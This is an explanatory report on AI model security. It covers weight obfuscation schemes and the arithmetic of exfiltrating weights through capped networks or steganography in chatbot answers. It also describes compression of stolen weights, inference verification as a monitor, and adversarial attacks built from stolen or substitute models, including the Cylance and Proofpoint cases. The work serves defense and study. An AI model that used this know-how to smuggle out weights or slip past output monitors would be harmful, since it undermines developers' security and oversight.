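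Zheng and colleagues propose a scheme called ConvShatter that splits each filter of an image model into a damaged version and a weighted sum of shared pieces:

**filter = damaged filter + a₁ × piece 1 + a₂ × piece 2 + …**

The graphics processor receives the damaged filters and the pieces, mixed with decoys and in shuffled order. The secure area keeps the multipliers *a₁*, *a₂* and so on, and the correct order. In the tests, the attacker had up to 10 percent of the training data and knew how the scheme worked. The table compares the accuracy of the attacker's copy with that of a copy made through black-box access alone:

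| Protection | Accuracy relative to a black-box copy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| Magnitude | 2.44 |
| Soter | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 |

With three of the older schemes, an attacker got almost as much as with no protection, or at least nearly twice as much as with black-box access. ConvShatter's score below 1 is less impressive than it looks, because it means the attacker did worse by using the scrambled weights than by ignoring them and copying the model from its answers. A scheme like this can at best reduce an attacker to black-box access, and GroupCover already came close to that.

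ConvShatter's clearer advantage is speed. It ran at about 71 percent of the baseline system's speed, compared with 56 percent for GroupCover. These results cover only small image models and assume that nobody can break into the secure area. The paper also looks unfinished, because the 16 percent reduction in overhead given in its abstract is followed by a note to replace the figure with the real one.

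Schemes for protecting language models have had similar weaknesses. The ArrowMatch attack matches scrambled weights to those of a public model by direction, then uses the protected model's answers to correct their lengths. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes ArrowCloak, a defense that shuffles and scales the weights and uses a mask to disguise their directions. Its designers built the mask from a small number of patterns so that removing it would take little computation. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks the scheme by exploiting that simplicity.

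In every such scheme, the secure area has to undo the scrambling with much less work than the original calculation, or there is little point in using the graphics processor. But a scramble that is simple to undo tends to leave patterns an attacker can find. Putting the graphics processor inside the protected area, as NVIDIA does on its servers, avoids the need to scramble the weights.

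## Carrying the weights out of the network

An intruder who can read a model's weights still has to copy them to a machine outside the developer's control. Security specialists call this step exfiltration. Because weights are so large, the speed of the connection matters:

**time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second**

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

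| What the thief sends | Size | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code TeamPCP said it took from Mistral | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| A model with 1 trillion 8-bit parameters | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A model the size of Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 144 days |
| A model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters | 3.6 TB | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 333 days |

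A developer can therefore slow a thief down by capping egress, meaning all the data that leaves the network, legitimate or not. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data center, an intruder can't steal more than that over its network, even if nobody has noticed them or knows how they got in.

A cap on outbound data does little to protect anything small, such as source code, research notes or passwords. It also has to cover every copy of the weights. If a developer keeps encrypted backups somewhere less secure, a thief can copy those at full speed and then only has to get the decryption key past the cap.

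### How low the cap can go

The cap has to leave room for the model's answers to users. Greenblatt (2024) made an early detailed case for the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, and argued that whether a cap works depends on how much text a model produces compared with its own size. If a future model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, and software could compress the text to a tenth of a bit per token, all the books would take up 10 terabytes. Greenblatt guessed that the model itself might take up 100 terabytes, so a cap could let the books out and still keep most of the weights in.

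The comparison looks much worse for a model the size of Kimi K3, since 10 terabytes is more than six times the size of its files. Greenblatt later added that the strategy had become somewhat less compelling because developers were moving toward smaller models, and that models now do much of their reasoning in text that users never need to receive, which reduces the traffic. In the original post, Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that a cap could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance that compressing and restricting output would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees.

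*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a popular service with 100 million daily users, each receiving about ten pages of text a day. Uncompressed, that text comes to 3 terabytes a day. If outgoing data were capped just above this level, a thief with the whole connection could take a 3.6-terabyte model in about 29 hours. But users need most of the connection, so the thief can use only a small part of it.

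A developer can set a much lower cap on outgoing data for a model that has no outside users. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for resisting the most capable states, proposes keeping such models on a network with no outside connections. The machines that use the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves" on that network, each in a single building and with a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Staff would use encrypted drives to move anything too large to send within that limit.

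The draft is aimed mainly at companies close to automating their own AI research, whose best models may be worth more inside the company than as a product. The limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day, carried on drives, but they list this as an open question.

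### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

If a service has outside users, its developer can also inspect the outgoing traffic and block anything that doesn't look like an answer. A thief may then try steganography, hiding data inside other data that looks innocent. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues study, the thief already controls an inference server, can read the unencrypted weights, and runs many ordinary-looking user accounts. The server hides pieces of the weights in its answers to those accounts, and the thief puts the pieces back together.

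Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

**T = Mc ÷ (ENs)**

- **T** is the number of days the theft takes.
- **M** is the size of the model in bits.
- **c** is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 1/32 means 32-fold compression.
- **E** is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- **N** is the number of accounts the thief uses each day.
- **s** is the fraction of those bits that can carry hidden data.

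If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of discovering the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing is:

**(1 − p)ᵀ**

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, roughly what outsiders have guessed for GPT-4, so M is 28.8 trillion bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts, a tenth of the output can carry hidden data, and *p* is 0.001. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, so the thief collects 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion hidden bits a day. Stealing the whole model would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years.

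The table applies the formula to each of the paper's four kinds of service. The percentages are the thief's chances of finishing undetected.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed weights | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| Text and one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.4 hours (over 99.9%) |
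| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours (over 99.9%) | 7 minutes (over 99.9%) |

Adding one image a day to the text speeds up the theft more than compressing the weights 32-fold does. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that produce pictures and sound. The language model's servers would then need to send out only text, and the developer could cap their outgoing data at what text requires.

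Several of these inputs are guesses. The tenth comes from research on hiding data in text, but Brown and colleagues also apply it to images, speech and video for simplicity. The 200,000 accounts are 0.2 percent of the service's users, which they assume is the most a thief could run without obvious signs of fraud. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft would take 51 years and the version with images about a year. Checking the identity of heavy users could therefore help protect the weights even after a thief has broken into the server.

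A bigger weakness, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, is that their model assumes a fixed chance of detection. In the model, a server that alters millions of answers a day is no more likely to attract attention than one that alters ten, so taking the weights out quickly looks safer than it probably is.

Suppose instead that the daily chance of detection rises in proportion to the hidden data, so that *p = k × ENs* for some constant *k*. When *p* is small, the thief's chance of success is close to e^(−pT), and:

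**pT = kENs × Mc ÷ (ENs) = kMc**

The number of accounts and the amount of output cancel out, so a thief runs the same total risk whether working quickly or slowly, and only compression improves the odds. The truth probably lies between the two versions, since some clues, such as an unfamiliar program on the server, don't depend on how much data leaves.

### Compressing the stolen weights

A thief can compress a model more heavily than a developer who quantizes it, because the developer needs the result to work immediately, while the thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows.

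Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. The compressed file stores only the list and a record of which pattern replaces each group. The method repeats this process on the remaining errors up to four times. After decompressing each model, the researchers retrained it on ordinary text and, if it was a model that follows instructions, on examples of good answers.

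The researchers tested two versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores about 25 percent. They compared their method with AQLM, an advanced way of compressing models for normal use.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score, compressed and retrained | MMLU score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5) | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
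| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5) | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points, whereas AQLM's results at that level of compression were no better than chance. Retraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014 percent of the 7 trillion in the model's original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same retraining, so the abilities must have come from the compressed weights.

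Going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, though the paper calls it 16-fold. The theft example assumes 32-fold compression, or 0.5 bits per parameter, which is heavier compression than any tested on Qwen2. Even at 0.58 bits, the smaller model lost 8 points. With the 14-fold compression that worked well, the text-only theft would take 431 days instead of 188, and the version with images would take 8.5 days instead of 3.7.

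The larger Qwen2 model did worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per parameter. At 3 bits, the new method was no better than AQLM. The larger model was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller one, so more retraining might have closed the gap. This test therefore doesn't show whether large models are easier or harder to steal in compressed form.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They estimate that Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They base this on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low, and did not run full evaluations of the compressed model. The average squared difference is a poor substitute for those evaluations because it also depends on how large the original weights were. If most weights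 are close to zero, replacing them all with zero gives a small average error even though it makes the model useless.

Compression also saves less when a model's weights are already stored at low precision. Kimi K3's weights take up about 4.5 bits per parameter, so going down to 1.15 bits would shrink them only about fourfold. Compressing them takes computing time on the server, which somebody might notice, although a thief could compress them in small pieces.

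Even with these corrections, a developer shouldn't base a cap on the size of the files on its disks. If a slightly damaged copy is good enough for the thief, those files could be several times larger than what the thief needs to send out, or more than ten times larger for a model stored at 16 bits.

### Making the weights harder to compress or assemble

A developer can try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to keep its performance while making the rows of its weight tables less alike, which leaves fewer patterns for compression to exploit. This made the model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress.

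They also tested a "moving target" defense, an idea from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The developer regularly changes the weights in a way that leaves the answers the same, so pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. This is possible because some parts of a language model use two tables of weights, *W_Q* and *W_K*, only through their product. The developer can transform one table and apply the opposite transformation to the other:

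**(O⁻ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(OW_K) = W_QᵀW_K**

The defense changes the individual weights but not their product, so a thief can use the product to convert the stolen pieces to a common form. In a test on one layer, the researchers recovered useful weights after a few dozen steps of training. Doing this for the whole model at once was much harder. The defense might therefore delay a thief, but Brown and colleagues don't think it is enough alone. They prefer hiding a watermark in the weights, which helps identify a stolen copy but doesn't prevent the theft.

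### Compressing the answers

The developer can use compression too, because the fewer bits the legitimate answers take up, the lower it can set the cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several ways to do this using a second, less valuable model that runs outside the protected area.

The simplest uses the second model's predictions. Identical copies of the small model run on both sides of the cap and estimate how likely each possible next token is. The sender then needs very few bits for a token that both copies expected:

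**bits needed = −log₂(probability)**

A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Without compression, each token takes about 17 bits. The method doesn't change the answer the user receives. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, it reduced the text to 18 percent of its uncompressed size. Fine-tuning the small model on the topic of the conversation halved that to 9 percent.

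At 9 percent, the 3 terabytes of daily text in Brown's example would shrink to around 130 gigabytes, assuming 1.4 tokens per word. But with 32-fold compression, the stolen model would take about 113 gigabytes. Compressing the answers roughly offsets the thief's compression of the weights, so the developer still has to stop the thief from using much of the traffic.

Developers can compress text further if they accept some changes to it. When Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition math problems as briefly as possible, the compressed result was under 4 percent of the original size. The short version might not satisfy users who want a full explanation.

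The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model answers the user's question, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its answer. The large model replies with ten bits, and the small model revises its answer. Because the small model writes everything users see, the large model's outgoing data could be capped at an extremely low level.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a small and a large model from Anthropic. On easier benchmarks, Haiku went on to solve 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had first got wrong and a larger model had got right. On harder benchmarks, it solved 7 to 38 percent of such problems.

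Much of that gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On a set of school math problems, Haiku fixed 23 percent of its errors with Opus's replies and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On a harder math competition, it did better without Opus. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku reached 67 percent on them alone. In the main tests, Opus was also given the correct answer before it replied, which wouldn't happen in real use. The method is promising for very sensitive models, but it is far from replacing normal access to one.

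### Recomputing the answers to find hidden data

To hide data in text, a compromised server has to choose some words the model would not have chosen. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding those words by recomputing the answers on a separate machine.

This is possible because a language model's choices are less random than they seem. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using a stream of numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the software should pick the same token again. The check works as follows:

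1. The computer that passes messages between users and the inference server records each request, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server selects some of these records at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each recorded answer and works out which token the model would have picked at every position.
4. It flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to pick, and the security team investigates.

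The verification server already has the whole answer, so it can check all the tokens at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating them one at a time. It can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Even answers that nobody has tampered with don't always match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5 percent of the points in the answers had more than one continuation. With a small Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 0.2 percent.

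A careful thief can hide data only at these forks, where the checker has to accept more than one token:

**hidden bits at one position ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens)**

If the check accepts only one token at a given position, the thief can't hide any data there, and if it accepts two, the thief can hide one bit. Without a check, the thief could choose any token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 and send about 17 bits per token.

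Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open-weight models, using 500 ordinary chatbot prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity, or about one hidden bit for every 12 tokens. The theft would take more than 200 times as long as it would at full capacity.

The 0.5 percent is an upper limit for those prompts, and a real thief would probably achieve less. But thieves can write their own prompts, and might find some that produce many more forks. The researchers leave open how much this would help. They also tested only text. According to Brown's figures, a thief could get the weights out much faster through an unchecked image service.

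For text, replacing the 0.1 in Brown's formula with 0.005 would lengthen the compressed theft from 188 days to about ten years. This estimate is rough because the two papers count the bits in text differently.

#### Two numbers to correct

The paper gives two false-positive rates for the same result: 10⁻² (1 percent) in the abstract and 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent) in the list of contributions. An honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five flagged tokens on average at the higher rate, while only about one such answer in 20 would contain any at the lower rate. Either way, the security team would need to set its alarm for repeated flags, but hidden data would be much harder to pick out at the higher rate.

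The paper also gives the example of a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, where the theft would take about one day without the check and more than 200 days with it. The one-day figure assumes that "Gb" means gigabytes and that the thief could use all of the traffic. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits are only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would then take eight days without the check.

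#### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts by how much time the developer has to respond:

- **Fast leaks** finish before anyone can step in. If a thief controls 10,000 servers, each needs to send only 100 megabytes of a 1-terabyte model, which takes less than a second at 1 gigabit per second.
- **Intermediate leaks** last days or weeks, so a security team has a chance to notice and stop them.
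- **Slow leaks** last months or years. By the time the thief has the whole model, it may no longer be worth much.

Verification is meant to force a thief to choose between a slow leak and a high risk of detection. It can't stop a fast leak if it checks answers after they are sent, because a thief who already has the weights may not care about being discovered. The developer could hold each answer until the verification server approves it, but users would wait longer. A strict cap on egress limits fast leaks more directly, so the two defenses work best together.

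#### What the developer has to trust

The limit holds only if the intruder controls the inference server and not the system that checks it. Rinberg and colleagues make several assumptions:

- The verification server runs the right code, and an intruder can't use it as another way to send out the weights.
- The logs record every message exactly as it left, and nobody can change them later.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
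- The intruder can't choose the seeds. Otherwise, the intruder could try many seeds until one produced an honest-looking answer that carried the right data.
- Every answer matches a real request, and there is no other way out, such as a signal in the timing of the replies.

These conditions are hard to meet, because an intruder who spread through the network as the agents did at Hugging Face might also reach the logs or the verification server. The verification server is easier to protect, though, because it doesn't have to be fast and needs to send out very little data. A developer could disconnect it from most of the network, or run several such servers with a separate team in charge of each. The method also needs adapting for services that use a small model to draft text for a larger one, a common way to speed up answers.

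### What developers have put in place

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security than its earlier models and began limiting how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold model weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls these limits "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and describes them as one of more than 100 security measures. Security software can also block traffic when it detects unusual use of the connection. The announcement doesn't specify the speed limit.

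Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected. It did not claim that the controls could already stop a determined thief. An early benefit was that setting limits required the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect and respond to other problems.

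In the longer report published with the announcement, Anthropic calls the limits experimental and says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The security standard it was meeting covers criminal groups, corporate spies and employees with ordinary access, but not state attackers or more sophisticated insiders, who are the most likely to have the patience for a theft that takes months.

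A network limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a drive. To help prevent that, Anthropic requires employees who need the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

Inference verification may also have been used outside the laboratory. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, and the acknowledgments thank Jacob Lagerros for practical insights from implementing the scheme in unnamed "real-world settings". Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard that includes the weight enclaves, but this doesn't commit either company to building them. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach that level of protection by 2028 or 2029, and warns them to start early because new buildings and secure chips take years to plan.

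## Using stolen knowledge to fool the original system

A thief who has copied a model can use the copy to prepare attacks on the original, which is usually still running. The thief usually looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. An adversarial example might get a malicious email past a spam filter or make a virus look like a safe program. For chatbots, the equivalent is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model disregard its safety rules.

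In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, began a public collection of attacks that they had found to work on commercial AI systems. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), attackers stole a model as a step toward evading it, and combined AI-specific methods with ordinary ones such as phishing and lateral movement. Of the 28 businesses Microsoft surveyed, 25 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their AI systems.

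### What the weights tell an attacker

White-box access helps because the weights show how each part of an input affects the output. Take a very simple model that reads three numbers and calculates a score:

**score = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1**

The weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, and the final −1 is a constant called the bias. Suppose the model accepts an input if the score is 0 or more and otherwise rejects it. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 0.5, so the model accepts it. An attacker wants the model to reject it, but can change each number by only 0.2, up or down. There are eight ways to do that:

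| Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ | Change to x₃ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | **−0.2** |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 1.2 |

Only the first row changes the decision. It moves each number in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, so someone who knows the weights can write it down immediately, while someone guessing at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

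The same idea works on neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues introduced what they called the fast gradient sign method:

**x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)**

- **x** is the original input, and **x'** is the altered one.
- **L** is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is.
- **∇L** is the gradient of the loss. For each number in the input, it gives how fast the loss rises when that number rises.
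- **sign** keeps only the direction, replacing each positive value with +1 and each negative value with −1.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the size of the change to each number.

In the small example, the right answer is to accept, so the loss rises when the score falls. The signs of the gradient are therefore −1, +1, −1, the opposite of the weights' signs. With ε = 0.2, the formula gives (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), the input in the first row of the table.

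The formula ignores the size of each part of the gradient because, if no number may change by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving every number the full distance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that, to get one particular wrong answer, the attacker can calculate the loss for that answer and subtract the change instead of adding it.

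### Why small changes can have large effects

A picture contains thousands of numbers, and a tiny change to each can add up. Suppose a model like the one above has 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move each input by 0.001 in the right direction and change the score by 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 5. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by only about 0.05, a hundredth as much.

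Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though more complicated, behave enough like simple sums for the effect to carry over. An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient by backpropagation, which training programs use to decide how to adjust the weights. One pass through the network gives the direction in which to change each number in the input.

The gradient is accurate only near the original input, so one large step may fail to fool the model. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and keeps the total change within the same limit. This refinement produced better results than the single-step method, which its inventors had designed for speed.

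Even the single step worked well on early image models. In one of Goodfellow's tests, a network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered examples, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a later test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the error rate was 63 to 69 percent whether ε was 2 or 32. Very small changes therefore caused nearly as many errors as changes 16 times larger.

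Those models are about a decade old, and their error rates are a poor guide to how often a thief could fool a current chatbot. Text comes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by 0.001, and the formula doesn't apply directly. A chatbot may also have separate filters that check questions and answers, which someone who stole only the main model's weights would not have.

### Training a substitute

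A thief who gets only the architecture or the training data can still use it to train a substitute, a model that does the same job as the target. The thief then uses the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples and tries them on the target. Researchers call it transfer when an example made for one model also fools another.

Transfer works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up similar patterns. The substitute's weights don't have to match the original's exactly. In the small example, a substitute with weights of 0.4, −0.8 and 1.5 would lead the attacker to the same altered input as the real weights, because their signs are the same.

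The attack can also work when the substitute has one sign wrong. If the substitute's first weight were negative, the score would be exactly 0, as in the second row of the table, and the attack would narrowly fail. Increasing the change from 0.2 to 0.25 would lower the score to −0.125 and flip the decision. But if the substitute had the wrong sign for the third and largest weight, the attacker's changes would raise the score, and larger changes would raise it further. A poor substitute therefore forces the attacker to make larger, more noticeable changes, or prevents the attack from working at all.

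A thief who has the training data can train the substitute on the same examples as the target. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalog that grew out of the work with Microsoft, notes that knowing the architecture lets the thief build a more realistic imitation. User logs may also help, because they pair real inputs with the model's answers, which an outsider would otherwise have to collect by sending questions.

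In 2021, researchers at the security company Kaspersky tested what attackers could do with partial knowledge of a model by attacking one of the company's own malware detectors. The model ran on Kaspersky's servers, but software on the customer's computer first measured features of each file, such as its structure and the text it contained. The researchers reverse engineered that software to learn which features the model used. They then scanned a collection of safe and malicious files, recorded how the detector classified them, and trained a substitute model on the results. Using gradients from the substitute, they altered malicious files so that most of them got past the real detector while still carrying the same malware.

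Attacks built on a copy can also work against the original in language software. In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sent text to public translation services and used the results to train an imitation of nearly the same quality. Adversarial inputs that they built on the imitation also worked on the live websites of Google Translate and Systran, making them change chosen words, produce vulgar text or drop whole sentences. The researchers did this without breaking into either company, but they used published papers to choose similar architectures and datasets, so a thief with the real ones would have had a head start.

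### Microsoft's rehearsal against its own cloud

Microsoft's exercise on Azure, its cloud service, combined an ordinary intrusion with an attack on a model. The company's red team, employees who play the part of attackers, set out to disrupt an internal service. MITRE describes these steps:

1. The team gathered information about the model it wanted to attack.
2. It entered the network with a valid account.
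3. It found the model file and the training data, and copied both out by conventional means.
4. It used them offline to create adversarial inputs.
5. It sent those inputs to the live service through an exposed interface, first to check that they worked and then to carry out the attack, which succeeded.

Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* covers a talk by Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft about what appears to be the same exercise. The model assigned each program a user requested to a physical machine. The team found requests that would make the model overload one machine. They then logged in with a different account, made those requests and ran programs that used as much computing power as they could. Other users' programs on that machine stopped getting the resources they needed.

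The two accounts disagree about what the team took. In Anderson's version, the team never had the model itself, but it could read the training data and key parts of the software that collected the data. From these the team built what Anderson called a "poor man's" replica, which was probably not identical to the real model. If that is right, the exercise was a substitute attack rather than a white-box one. This version is more worrying for a defender, because guarding the model file would not have prevented the attack.

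Anderson also said the team worked offline because it didn't know what logging or monitoring Microsoft had attached to the live model, and experimenting on it might have given the team away. With the replica, the team could develop the whole plan first and send only requests it expected to work.

Anderson advised companies to protect the training data as well as the model, and to add simple checks on the model's decisions. In this case, a limit on how much work the model could assign to one machine might have stopped the attack even if the model still made the wrong choice.

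### The Cylance malware detector

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. The model ran on customers' computers, so anyone who obtained the product also had a copy of the model. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get most malware past it.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the company's researchers turned on detailed logging in Cylance's product and found that it gave each file a score from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the safest. The model file was encrypted, but the researchers could recover the key from the program. They could also call the product's scoring code directly, which let them test as many files as they liked.

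The detector converted each file into 7,000 features and passed them through three tables of weights to get a score. Changing thousands of features would have taken a lot of work, but many of them depended on text in the file, which is easy to add without affecting how a program runs. The product also had a short list of exceptions for particular programs, including a well-known online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance might have retrained the model to treat this game as safe, which might have biased the model toward text found in the game.

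They added text from the game's program to the end of a hacking tool, which raised its score from −852 to 999. They later used the model's contents to cut the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes. They didn't need to calculate a gradient for any of this, because they understood which features the model relied on and had a private copy to test.

MITRE attributes the success to the exceptions, which it describes as a second model that could overrule the first. Skylight, however, reports that its researchers considered imitating a program on the list of exceptions but decided this was unlikely to work, because it would have meant matching thousands of features. Instead, they used the list as a clue to the main model's bias. Skylight's account is more convincing because it comes from the people who did the work and includes the change in score.

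Estimates of the success rate also vary:

| Source | Share of malicious files that got through |
|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber, ten most common types of malware in May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber, 384 files | Close to 90% |
| SecurityWeek, on the same 384 files | Over 83% |
| CERT Coordination Center, on the reported results | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal test | 50% |

The internal test may have used different files. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to software flaws, concludes that an attacker would need little effort whether the bypass works 50 or 85 percent of the time. An attacker who fails with one file can try another.

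BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. But Skylight had already run altered malware on machines protected by Cylance, and no other component blocked it.

### The Proofpoint email filter

Proofpoint sells a filter that gives each incoming email a set of scores and uses them to block spam and malicious messages. Until at least September 2019, the filter left those scores in the email's header, which contains technical information that most people never see.

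Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They trained a small neural network to imitate the filter, using the emails and one of the scores, which ran from about 1 to 999, with higher numbers meaning safer. They studied this copy offline and learned which words raised or lowered the score. MITRE reports that they then wrote malicious emails that scored well with the real filter and got through, but it gives no success rate.

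The scores mattered because an attacker learns far more from a number than from a yes or no. In the small example, an attacker who can see scores needs only four queries to work out the whole model. The first gives the score for the original input, and the other three each change one number by 0.2. If raising the third number increases the score by 0.4, its weight must be 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. An attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" learns nothing from those queries, because changing one number by 0.2 never flips the decision. A real filter is more complicated, but hiding the scores makes it harder to copy and has almost no downside.

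INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in a Spanish government institute's list of software flaws, rates the Proofpoint problem as low severity (3.7 out of 10). This may understate its importance, because although an attacker can't use Proofpoint's email scores to break into a computer, they can use them to deliver a phishing email that leads to a stolen password.

### Do attackers need to steal the model?

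None of these three cases involved criminals; MITRE classes them all as exercises. Two required no break-in at the company that made the model, so one could reasonably object that white-box attacks aren't worth much worry, because attackers can often fool a model without stealing anything.

Good evidence supports the objection. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks tested a detector that looks for web addresses generated by malware. They altered the addresses using a method that was not specific to the detector. After one small insertion in each address, the detection rate fell below 25 percent for all 16 malware families they tried.

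Criminals have fooled identity checks with schemes that required no knowledge of the model's weights. Two people in China fooled a government tax office's face-recognition system with videos made from photographs and fraudulently collected $77 million. A man in the United States got past an identity check with forged driver's licenses and photographs of himself in wigs, and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments.

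White-box access can mislead an attacker. Some defenses distort a model's gradients without removing its underlying mistakes, an effect called gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites experiments in which gradient masking made models with one common defense more resistant to white-box attacks than to black-box ones. Stolen weights are still useful, because a thief can also run black-box attacks on the stolen copy and then use whichever method works best.

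Stealing a model lets an attacker practice on a copy without limit and without being watched. Suppose an attack works once in every thousand attempts. Against a live service, the attacker would need about a thousand tries on average, and the developer could notice the failures and slow or close the account. With a stolen copy, the attacker can make those attempts offline and send the live service only the one that worked. MITRE notes that defenders find such preparation hard to counter because it happens on machines they can't see.

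Stealing a model therefore helps an attacker more if outsiders had less access to it before. Stealing Cylance's model from the company's servers would have helped little, because customers already had it and could test it in private. An attacker would gain much more from stealing a model that runs only on a closely monitored server and shows users no scores.

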